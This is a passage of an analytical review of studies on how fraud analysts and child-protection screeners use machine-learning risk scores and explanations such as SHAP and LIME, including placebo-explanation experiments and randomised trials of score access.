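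About an eighth of the payments in each condition of the 2021 study went to all three analysts, to test whether they would agree more often when given more information. Pairs of analysts agreed on 77% of these payments with the data alone, 63% with the score, and between 64% and 85% with explanations. But the score condition had only about 25 shared payments, too few to conclude much from its 63% agreement.

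There is firmer evidence that the explanations differ between tools. For the same payment and score, SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of their listed inputs in common, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%, so an analyst could get quite different reasons depending on which tool the retailer had installed. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available inputs, and one input appeared in about 90% of them. An input that appears that often cannot do much to distinguish one payment from another. Analysts rated LIME below the other two tools for helping them decide faster.

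### What changed in 2022

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the same analysts, retailer, model and three explanation methods, but changed much of the rest to match the analysts' normal work. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, its actual rate among reviewed payments. Analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, who would look further or contact the customer. Every condition had 500 payments. The main measure of a good decision was now the money the retailer lost, rather than accuracy.

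The new base rate alone explains a good part of the gap in accuracy between the two experiments. In 2022, analysts with the score caught 49% of frauds and wrongly declined 12% of legitimate payments. With 15% fraud, those rates give an accuracy of 82% (0.15 × 0.49 + 0.85 × 0.88). In a sample that was half fraud, the same behaviour would give 69%.

The arithmetic effect of the base rate cannot explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other, because the base rate is constant within each. Calibration might be part of the reason. Raising the share of fraudulent payments from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds of fraud at every score by 5.7, so a payment that would ordinarily have a 15% chance of being fraudulent has a 50% chance in the 2021 sample. Analysts who relied on the scores' usual meaning at the retailer would have let too much fraud through. That could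 explain why the share of frauds they caught fell from 36% to 25%, but not why the share of legitimate payments they declined rose from 16% to 20%. With only 200 payments per condition, some of the drop may also be luck.

The 2022 accuracy figures can also mislead. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves every payment catches no fraud but is still right 85% of the time, which is more accurate than the analysts were in any condition.

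Most of the 28 seconds that the score saved per payment came from fewer escalations to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior colleague would always get an escalated payment right, and added ten minutes for the extra work. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments with the data alone and 2.2% with the score, so escalations added about 35 seconds to the first average and 13 to the second. Without that added time, the average fell only from about 44 seconds to 38. The size of the total saving therefore depends on the ten-minute assumption.

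Even without escalation time, analysts took four to eleven seconds longer per payment with an explanation than with the score alone. They spent about 42 seconds with LIME, 48 with SHAP and 49 with TreeInterpreter. In the paper's own comparison, which includes escalation time, SHAP slowed them by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, both statistically significant differences. LIME slowed them by six seconds, which was not statistically significant.

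### Counting the money

Accuracy gives the same weight to a $20 mistake and a $2,000 one, and to a missed fraud and an insulted customer. Percent dollar regret (PDR), the measure that Amarasinghe and colleagues devised, is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = 1 − (realised revenue ÷ possible revenue)

Each decision contributes revenue in proportion to the value of the payment, v.

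| Decision | Revenue | With the paper's values |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a legitimate payment | (1 + λ)v | 4v |
| Decline a legitimate payment | ((1 − β) + (1 − δ)λ)v | 3.2v |
| Decline a fraud | 0 | 0 |
| Approve a fraud | αv | −3v |

λ is what the customer will spend in future, as a multiple of this payment, and the researchers set it at 3. β is the chance of losing the sale after a wrongful decline, set at 0.5 because the customer may just try another card. δ is the chance of losing the customer for good, set at 0.1. α, set at −3, covers the lost goods, the card companies' charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The researchers based these rough figures on past transactions and conversations with the analysts. With these values, a wrongful decline costs 0.8v (4v minus 3.2v) and a missed fraud costs 3v, nearly four times as much.

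The paper also prints the measure as a single fraction:

PDR = [(β + δλ) × value of legitimate payments declined + α × value of frauds approved] ÷ [(1 + λ) × value of all legitimate payments]

This version has a sign error. The top line adds up losses, but α is negative, so each missed fraud would *reduce* the regret. To match the definition, each missed fraud has to count as +3 in the top line.

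Suppose analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. They approve eight of the frauds and decline ten legitimate payments. Possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. The wrongful declines cost 10 × $80 = $800 and the missed frauds cost 8 × $300 = $2,400, so the PDR is 3,200 ÷ 34,000, or 9.4%. With the sign as printed, the PDR would be −4.7%, which would imply that the retailer profited from the mistakes.

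| Change from the example | Accuracy | Loss | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | $3,200 | 9.4% |
| Five fewer wrongful declines | 87% | $2,800 | 8.2% |
| Five more frauds caught | 87% | $1,700 | 5.0% |
| Every payment approved | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

Two analysts who are both 87% accurate can therefore lose quite different amounts. In 2022, the score raised accuracy by almost six points, but nearly all of the gain came from fewer wrongful declines, which cost little. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with or without the score, and PDR fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

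With explanations, PDR was 9.7% to 11.6%, slightly worse than with the score alone, though the difference was again not significant. The researchers repeated the calculation with other values for each parameter, including a missed fraud costing from one to six times the payment, and found no combination that produced a significant difference between conditions.

However, the measure is noisy because a few expensive frauds can dominate it. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, recalculated the results with 90% confidence intervals of 6.8% to 11.2% for the score alone and 8.7% to 14.5% for LIME. An effect of one percentage point might matter a good deal to a large retailer, but it would be undetectable in data like these.

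### Explanations made of nothing

Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo explanations to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply having one. One listed inputs picked at random from those the model uses, which made it look plausible. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp, the last two digits of the internet address, or whether the amount contained a 4. Both used red and green at random. The researchers mixed the two kinds so that analysts wouldn't see a long run of obviously useless explanations.

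| What analysts saw | PDR | Frauds caught | Payments escalated | "I'm sure" of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 49% | 5.9% | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49% | 2.2% | 24% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 38% | 3.2% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 41% | 2.8% | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 39% | 2.6% | 36% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 39% | 1.2% | similar to score alone |
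| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 30% | 1.6% | similar to score alone |

A placebo list of random inputs did as well as SHAP explanations by the retailer's measure. Neither improved anything, whereas the highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed did.

The number of frauds caught is more worrying. Analysts caught about half of the frauds with the score alone and about four in ten with real explanations. This difference could be chance, since each condition had only around 75 frauds, and the random list had a similar result. But analysts also declined significantly fewer payments with SHAP and LIME than with the score alone, so the explanations may have made them a little more willing to approve payments.

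Martin and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained useful information that busy analysts had missed. They replaced the analysts with machine-learning models trained on 1,000 examples to spot fraud from the same material: the payment, the score and, in some versions, an explanation. The models had a PDR of 9.7% without explanations and between 7.1% and 10.3% with them. The margins of error overlapped, so the explanations did not clearly help the models either. The simulation is a rough guide, because it used different payments to test each method and was no better than the raw fraud score at predicting what the real analysts would decide.

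### Surer, but no better

The analysts felt more confident when they had explanations. They chose the top rating, "I'm sure", for 24% of their decisions with the score alone and for 27% to 36% with explanations. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. The analysts also rated their information more highly, giving it one of the top two ratings for 54% of payments with the score alone and for 60% to 68% with an explanation.

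Analysts should ask for help less often when they are surer of a decision, and they did when they were given the score. Their confidence doubled and escalations fell by more than half. Adding explanations raised confidence again, but the escalation rate stayed between 2.6% and 3.2%, no lower than before. Analysts given placebo lists noticed that the lists were poor and rated their information far lower than in the data-only condition, even though they had the same data plus the score. Yet they escalated less than in any other condition.

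So the analysts could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this had no visible effect on how well they decided. A retailer that relied on its staff's opinions of the explanations would have chosen LIME, which had the highest confidence ratings and also the highest PDR. For the bank choosing between hiding its score and explaining it, investigators' approval of an explanation would likewise be poor evidence that it improved their decisions.

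Even the ratings are unstable. In 2021 the same analysts liked LIME least, though the questions were different, and a person may well find an explanation reassuring without thinking it saves time. Practice may matter too. Stated confidence tended to rise during the experiment, and SHAP, which had the smallest increase, was the first explanation the analysts saw. But practice can't fully explain the results, because the placebos came last and confidence fell.

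### What the analysts wanted instead

In interviews after the 2022 experiment, the analysts asked for context about the listed inputs, such as how they had matched past decisions, so that they could learn over time when to trust them. They also wanted the software to use the explanation to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details came first. This would reduce how much they had to read, whereas the list of six inputs had added to a page that was already full.

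Martin and colleagues explored a more drastic version, so far tried only with simulated analysts, in which the analyst sees only the score and the six listed inputs out of 112. With TreeInterpreter, the simulated analysts did almost as well this way as when they saw the full payment (a PDR of 7.2%, against 7.1%). With LIME, they did much worse than when they saw the full payment (15.2%, against 10.3%).

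A short list of inputs may not suit fraud analysts. Martin and colleagues asked the three analysts to rate, from 0 to 4, how important each input was for different reasons to suspect or clear a payment. The inputs in the explanations averaged a little over 2 for suspicious payments but only about 1.2 for legitimate ones. The analysts explained that when nothing is wrong, all the inputs matter about equally. One odd address can be enough to decline a payment, but an analyst has to find nothing odd anywhere before approving one, so a short list is little help with approvals.

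In the experiment, the analysts also lacked the regular feedback they get at work on how they are doing and which payments they got wrong. They might have learned to use the explanations with such feedback, and neither experiment can rule that out. Guo and colleagues propose an easier first step: watch people do the task without explanations, then choose explanations that supply what they are missing. Here the researchers used three popular general-purpose methods and asked the analysts about their needs afterwards.

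### How far three analysts can take you

Five hundred payments per condition reduce the uncertainty about payments. They do nothing about the uncertainty over analysts, because there were still only three. One of them was much faster than the other two. Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed for this with a regression that separated each analyst's usual speed from the effect of the condition, and the slowdown from SHAP and TreeInterpreter remained at 16 and 14 seconds. That makes it unlikely that one unusual person produced the result. It doesn't show that a fourth analyst would have behaved the same way. (These three were, however, all the analysts available for the retailer's system.)

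The fixed order is a bigger problem for some findings than for others. The analysts all worked from the data alone first, then with the score, then with explanations, so any effect of practice or boredom is mixed up with the effect of the new information. Practice usually makes people faster, so it could account for part of the time saved with the score, but it would have hidden a slowdown from explanations. The finding that explanations slowed the analysts down is therefore more reliable than the finding that the score sped them up, unless the analysts were getting tired.

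The 2022 experiment kept the lenient 10% significance level. Its main results on speed are also significant at the usual 5% level, with p-values of 0.0001 for the score's effect on time, 0.01 for SHAP's and 0.03 for TreeInterpreter's. Some smaller findings are significant only at the 10% level, such as the finding that irrelevant facts slowed analysts down (p = 0.08).

The result may also depend on which payments the analysts saw. They reviewed payments the model was least sure about, where its reasons are probably least clear-cut. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that explanations might help more in work that concentrates on the highest scores, such as choosing whom to offer a scarce service.

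### Students and the equivalence test

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) had 159 participants rather than three analysts, but most were students with some knowledge of machine learning. Although van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, the data had nothing to do with fraud. In the first experiment, an "alert" was a person whom a model had classed as earning more than $50,000 a year, and 102 undergraduates had to say whether the model was right.

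Each student judged ten alerts with the model's score and then the same ten again with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), but by itself that is little evidence that SHAP has no effect, because small or noisy experiments often miss real effects.

Weerts and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the effect is large, here at least five percentage points in either direction. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gain of that size and one against a loss. Both were significant (p < 0.001), so the researchers concluded that any effect of SHAP on accuracy was smaller than five points. They also found equivalence for mental effort, which students rated at 4.7 out of 9 without SHAP and 4.8 with it.

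This is better evidence of "no useful effect" than either fraud experiment offers, but the conclusion depends on the margin. The test doesn't rule out a three-point gain, which a firm that handles 10,000 alerts a year might value because it would mean 300 more correct decisions. The design also made a finding of no difference more likely, because people who have just given an answer tend to stick to it when they see the same case again.

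In a second experiment, 57 participants, mainly graduate students, judged predictions about school pupils' mathematics grades, and nobody saw the same case twice. SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy, but this time the estimate was too imprecise to confirm or contradict the first result. SHAP might have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

Participants' written reasoning is more informative. When SHAP gave weight to a pupil's absences, 11 of 29 people mentioned them, compared with 2 of 20 who saw the same pupil without SHAP. The explanation directed people's attention as intended but didn't lead them to better answers, perhaps because the input that matters most to a model's score isn't always the one that reveals its mistake.

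### A newer test with random order

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the most substantial recent experiment. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions on five datasets. One contained real card payments, and the others concerned credit, income and health in pregnancy. The screen showed the score, a chart of the four most influential inputs and short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants saw cases with different explanations, or with none, in random order, which removes the main weakness of the earlier fraud experiments.

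The researchers compared eight versions of the calculation behind SHAP. Each version replaces inputs it treats as unknown with something different, such as zero, the average value, values from other cases chosen at random, or values from similar cases. These choices can lead to different explanations of the same score.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. With the best one, the odds of a correct decision were 19% higher than without an explanation, but the margin of error runs from roughly 20% lower to 75% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. Two versions made the typical review longer, by 16% and 11%, and the others had little effect on review time.

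Explanations again raised participants' confidence. With three of the eight versions, the odds of a participant reporting a higher level of confidence were about 1.5 times the odds without an explanation. According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently" had this effect, which is too strong because two versions made almost no difference. The version that participants found clearest was not among the three that raised confidence most. The measures that researchers normally use to grade explanations did not predict which ones people would find clear or convincing. Explanations that concentrated on few inputs were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to understand.

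Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret this as a severe risk of automation bias, or overreliance, but their data don't quite show it. Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the score was wrong, but that would also happen if some cases were hard for both people and models. To demonstrate overreliance, the researchers would have to show that explanations made people follow wrong scores more often, which would normally have lowered accuracy somewhere. With more people and a better design, they did find the same pattern as in 2022, in which some explanations made people more confident in their decisions without making those decisions more accurate.

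All three fraud experiments involved researchers at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. This makes the findings more believable, because a vendor has little reason to publish disappointing results about a feature like explanations. But the findings all come from one circle of researchers, and independent work on the same question is scarce. *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) varies both a model's accuracy and whether it comes with explanations, but it measures how far participants trust the model. That kind of measure would have favoured the explanations in the 2022 experiment.

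## Child-protection workers screening referrals

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, many from teachers, doctors and police officers, who are legally required to report. Staff have minutes to decide whether to screen a report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, often without the family ever hearing of it. Wrongly screening out a report can leave a child with an abuser, while a needless investigation can distress a family for years and take up a visit that another child may have needed.

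In some places a single call worker decides whether to investigate a referral, but Colorado uses teams. In the county that Grimon and Mills (2026) studied for *Better Together*, three or four teams of about five people meet every weekday morning. One member looks up the family's records while another types notes, and the team talks until everyone agrees. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases. The operator of the risk score is therefore the whole team, and one member reads the score aloud.

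### A score from 1 to 20

The county's score predicts how likely the agency is to remove a child from home within two years. The model uses several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with the agency, and software converts the result into a rank from 1 to 20. The model does not use race, and it cannot use the new allegation because the text of incoming reports never reaches the servers that calculate the score.

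A child with no history can therefore get a low score when someone reports sexual abuse, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history can score 19 even when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, in which case the agency should not investigate. The score is not advice to screen a report in or out, so a team that screens out a report with a score of 19 has not necessarily rejected a correct prediction.

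The ranks are also easy to misread, and a score of 15 may sound more alarming than it is. In the trial county, the chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. About six in seven children who score 15 therefore stay at home, as do slightly more than half of those who score 20. The model is fairly good at ranking children. If one child was later removed by the agency and another was not, it ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

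Removal is a decision by the agency and only an indirect sign of harm. The designers chose to predict it because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which introduced the first such tool in 2016, originally predicted repeat reports as well. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the county dropped them because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. Yet the department's web page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years, rather than the likelihood of removal.

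### What is on the screen

Besides the work by Grimon and Mills, three papers describe what staff see. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) covers Douglas County, Colorado. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers a large county in the western United States. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers the first version of the Allegheny tool.

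| Place | Shown besides the main score | Reasons for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial county | A score for each child, with the highest one most prominent, and a chart of the removal rate at each score | None |
| Douglas County | A dial that places the score on the scale, and a chart of the removal rate at each score | None |
| Western county | A colour from green to red, and a category from "very low" to "very high" | None |
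| Allegheny County, 2016–2018 | A "mandatory screen-in" label if a child's removal score is 18 or more | None |

None of these tools gave a local explanation. Workers in the Colorado trial did know which inputs the model used and what it predicted, which is a modest global explanation. The screens added little, and workers often did not use even that. In both Colorado counties, teams discussed the score from 1 to 20 but ignored the chart showing what it meant.

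### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills tested whether access to the score protected children. Between November 2020 and March 2022, software randomly assigned households to two groups. Teams could open the score during the meeting for families in the first group, while for the second group the screen showed no score and teams worked as usual. The trial covered 4,681 children, who kept their assignment if someone reported them again. Teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes record it for at least 73% of the children for whom it was available.

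There was no third group with reasons for the score, so the trial cannot measure the added effect of an explanation.

The researchers judged the decisions by what happened to the children, using statewide hospital records to count admissions that often accompany abuse or neglect. Neither fraud experiment could measure outcomes for the retailer's customers. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer admissions with an injury, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. The overall rate of investigation did not change.

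The 21% estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The statistical evidence is stronger for an index that averages six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six components fell. Grimon and Mills had registered the components before the trial, but not the way they combined them. They also removed 544 children after an earlier draft, because the overflow meetings that handled those cases never consulted the tool. The reason is sensible, but the exclusion would be more convincing if they had planned it in advance.

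For 11% of the children in the score group, workers tried to open the score but found it temporarily unavailable. These children fared about the same as those in the control group, which supports the view that seeing the score had a real effect.

### Better choices without following the score

Teams with the tool did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. At every score, the chance of an investigation was nearly the same with or without the tool. Grimon and Mills point out that many high-scoring families already have an open case, and that the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the past year. Another investigation may therefore do little for these families.

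Teams with the score seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. Random assignment made the two groups of children alike at the start, and none of the screened-out children in either group were investigated. Less harm later among those in the score group would therefore mean that their teams were better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, though this is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children in families they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't.

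The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured this rule, children would have done no better than they did when workers saw the score and decided for themselves. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

Access to the score may also have reduced a racial bias in the workers' decisions. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores. This difference largely disappeared when teams could see the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of these comparisons rest on as few as 23.

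### Where the attention went

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by freeing workers' attention. Nearly all the information in it was already available to the team, but scattered across old records. The score summarised that history in one number, so workers could concentrate on the new report and on what had changed in the family since the last one. This explanation comes from research on mental workload, which distinguishes the effort of finding information from the effort of thinking about it.

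When the score was available, the notes that teams typed during their meetings were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). A statistical model also predicted from a meeting's topics whether the team had the score, but only slightly better than chance.

These changes in word counts are small, and the screen's layout may explain them. It lists a separate score for each child, so a note-taker may have written "sibling" more often just to record the numbers. The researchers did not measure how hard anyone was working. Meetings did not become significantly shorter, so if the score freed attention, the teams used it on the same case.

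A better argument for the theory is that nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases. When the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", access to the score lowered the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations. In the remaining cases it made no difference. The benefit was similarly concentrated in cases discussed for at least 15 minutes and in cases where the child had recently visited a hospital. However, children in difficult cases came to more harm to begin with, so there was more harm to prevent.

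Grimon and Mills admit that they cannot separate the effect of what the score showed from the effect of showing a score at all. Seeing any number might have reminded a team to think about the family's history. A placebo score could separate the two effects, as the placebo explanations did for the fraud analysts, but an agency would probably not agree to show random numbers about children at risk.

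### A county where supervisors acted on high scores

A second randomised trial also supports using the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the score alongside the usual case records. They placed more of the highest-scoring children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

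The Northampton supervisors acted on high scores, whereas the Colorado teams used the score without investigating more of the high-scoring children. Repeat reports are a weaker measure of success than hospital records because they depend on who sees the child and decides to call. In the Colorado trial, harm fell without a significant change in repeat reports. A child in foster care no longer lives with the people who were reported, so fewer calls might follow even if the placement was a mistake.

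A reviewer could also overestimate a score's accuracy when staff act on high scores. Suppose a score predicts removal, as the one in Colorado does, and staff respond to high scores by removing more children. The score will then look more accurate, partly because it influenced the decisions it was meant to predict.

Haim and Vaithianathan found smaller effects in the western county, where a software limitation allowed only the morning teams to see the score. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk children and moved some cases to a less intrusive form of assessment, but these effects faded over time. This evidence is weak. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but the county had no precise record of which earlier cases belonged to which session, so it is hard to know how much the sessions already differed.

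### What teams said about the number

Eiermann and colleagues had verbatim transcripts of the meetings, which the trials lacked. Their usable recordings covered 207 referrals across 41 meetings in Douglas County, where a random subset of the teams had access to the score. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on their initial deliberation.

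The teams were supposed to open the score only after this initial discussion. Most had reached a view by then, so the transcripts show whether the score changed it. A strict test of overreliance requires people to form a view before they see the score.

When the score matched the team's own view, workers said that it made sense and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. Such a match is weak reassurance if the team and the model relied on the same old records.

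Scores in the middle of the scale, such as 8 or 12, frustrated people because they had to choose between two actions and the score didn't favor either. "That's a very neutral number for me," one worker said of a 12. The chart could have helped if a team had decided in advance what chance of removal justified a visit and then looked up the score, but no team did so.

When the score differed from their own judgment, workers usually discounted it, saying that the model gave too much weight to history or to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or had no information about the circumstances. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 after a worker argued that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had made it home from school.

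Many of these objections were sound, since the model did not use the new report. Others were guesses, such as workers' expectation that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the Douglas County model did not use criminal records. The workers had attended three hours of training that covered the model's data, but some admitted that they had not read the materials. The bank's investigators had no list of the model's inputs, but putting such a list in the Douglas County training manual would have been little use because some workers would not have read it.

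Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker reminded the others that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, a team had screened out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. One worker was uncomfortable with screening it out because of its score of 20, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

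Both changes began when one person used the score to reopen a question the group had settled. But a confident colleague can also suppress such doubts by explaining why the score must be wrong. Grimon and Mills found no clear difference between large and small teams in how much the score reduced harm. They found signs that larger teams used it more fairly, but the county did not assign team sizes at random.

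### Why the two Colorado counties seem to disagree

In one Colorado county the score apparently prevented injuries, and in the other it hardly changed a decision, but these results conflict less than they seem to. Eiermann and colleagues found no relationship between scores and decisions (p = 0.72) and took this to confirm that the score rarely made workers reconsider. But Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship, in a trial where children still came to less harm. A score can help a team choose better which children scoring 17 to investigate, without making it more likely to investigate children with that score.

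When the team hears the score may also matter. In the trial county, a worker read out the score after the allegation but before the team deliberated, so it could influence what they discussed. In Douglas County, the team heard it after their initial discussion and mainly used it to confirm or challenge a conclusion. If the score works by directing attention, it should help more before the discussion than after. Neither study varied the timing, and the Douglas recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, when workers had little experience with it.

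### When the score was wrong

In Allegheny County, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros for part of the period after August 2016, so the tool calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. This allowed a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. The county later calculated the correct scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared them with the ones that call workers had seen.

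Workers treated cases with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the screen blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations were mostly worthwhile. More than half of the investigated families whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

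Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high, especially when the "mandatory" label was wrong too. They screened in 66% of all cases with the label, and 57% of those that should not have had it. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, controlling for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. They confirmed that workers caught scores that were too low. They also found a hint of overreliance when the label appeared by mistake, but there were only 41 such cases. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the label, so some may have followed it to avoid having to ask.

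The workers did not necessarily detect the fault. The fault did not occur at random, and when a family's history was missing from the calculation, it was still in the county's records. A worker who read those records would have seen a worrying case without suspecting the software. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the model should have displayed, whether or not it was accurate about the child.

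Even so, this is good evidence that people can compensate for a bad score if they have another source of information and time to read it. But many of these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might rely on it more. The findings also apply to an older version of the tool. The county replaced it in December 2018, changing the predicted outcome, data and display, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

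De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have exposed the fault or made it harder to catch. If the screen had listed the inputs, a worker might have noticed "no previous referrals" beside a family with several, and reported the error. Or the worker might have trusted the tidy list and seen no need to open the records, which would have left the child worse off than if the screen had shown only the score.

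### What screeners asked for

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, asked screeners in a Colorado county what they wanted to know and built a prototype to provide that information. They first gave three teams, made up of 19 social workers and supervisors, some of the county's past cases with a score but no explanation. The teams responded much as those in Douglas County had. They tended to disregard scores that contradicted their own judgment, and they were unsure what the number meant. "Wish we knew how we got to the score," one team said. Another said a high score had made them look at the family's history again.

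In interviews, the screeners were confident they would want to know why the model gave a particular score and how much each fact contributed. They were also interested in what could change about a child to reduce the risk, but the model only finds patterns in past records, so it cannot show what would make a child safer.

The researchers designed five pages and showed them to the screeners. Thirteen screeners then tried four of the pages on seven cases, and after each case they marked the pages that had helped.

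| Page | What it showed | Screeners' opinion | Helpful in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | How far each fact raised or lowered this score | The most useful page | 91.8% of case reviews |
| Factor distributions | Past children with the same score, and how many the agency removed | Too much for a live decision, useful for training | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | The new score after changing up to four facts | Easy to mistake for advice, useful for supervisors | 16.4% |
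| Factor importance | Which facts matter most to the model overall | Better suited to training | 0% |
| Similar cases | Histories of children with similar records | Could bias decisions | Not tested |

The case-details page shows a feature attribution calculated with SHAP. Screeners probably preferred it because it resembled what they already did. They spend much of a normal meeting listing "risk factors" and "protective factors" and weighing them against each other, and the page presented the model's inputs in those terms. Zytek and colleagues later added a view with the two lists side by side, as the screeners would write them. However, the page had an advantage in the test because it opened first.

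The less popular pages may still be useful for other tasks. Screeners thought a supervisor could use the sandbox to review past decisions, and county officials suggested using similar cases to examine odd predictions. Reviewers would do this work without a team waiting for the next case. Screeners never marked factor importance as helpful with a case, but they thought it could help train new colleagues.

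### What confused them

The prototype listed more than 400 facts, most of which had almost no effect on the score. It also listed a child's age several times, once as a number and again as a series of true-or-false statements about age groups, so one version could affect the score a great deal and another not at all. Screeners disliked interpreting "false" beside a statement when a plain sentence such as "child does not have siblings" would do. The final version shows ten facts by default, combines the duplicates and states only what is true.

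Rewording the explanations could not fix everything. One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the score and could not imagine how that was protective. The explanation may have been accurate about the model, which presumably reflected a pattern in how clerks fill in forms, but the screener wanted to learn about the child. Rudin's advice to use readable models would not have prevented the confusion. The model was already a weighted sum, which people often call readable, but the inputs also have to mean something to the people who read them.

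Explanations raised some screeners' trust and lowered others', often for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. The most common reason people gave for trusting a prediction was that the score matched their own intuition. Twelve people with no screening experience also took the test and reported relying heavily on the model in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the professionals. One admitted having no idea what was going on and deferring to the model completely. Experiments that recruit novices may therefore overestimate how far professionals would follow a score.

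Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations improved decisions. The written reports came from real cases, but the researchers generated the accompanying facts artificially to protect families' privacy, so there was no real outcome to check a decision against. The test also had no group that saw the score alone. The 91.8% is how often screeners found a page helpful, and the fraud analysts' high opinion of their explanations shows that such ratings can reveal little about the quality of decisions.

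A county could test the list of reasons as the Colorado trial tested the score, by showing it for some families and not for others. Grimon and Mills' account is a reason to do this before introducing the list everywhere. If the score helped because it spared teams a long search through the family's past, a list of ten items from that past could take up the attention the score had freed. But the list might also have corrected the Douglas County team that attributed a high score to a parent's drinking, or shown that the team was right.

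## Estimating apartment prices with a visible or hidden model

Some of the reasons in the *Sibyl* prototype baffled screeners even though its model was a simple weighted sum. A team at Microsoft Research used apartment prices to test more directly whether people decide better when they can see how a simple model works. The results bear on Rudin's argument that people should use a readable model, where one would do the job, rather than explain an opaque one afterwards.

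### The case for readable models

Rudin distinguishes an interpretable model, whose actual calculation is simple enough for people to follow, from a black box with an explanation attached. A black box may be too complicated to follow or merely secret. The explanation is usually a second model that approximates the black box.

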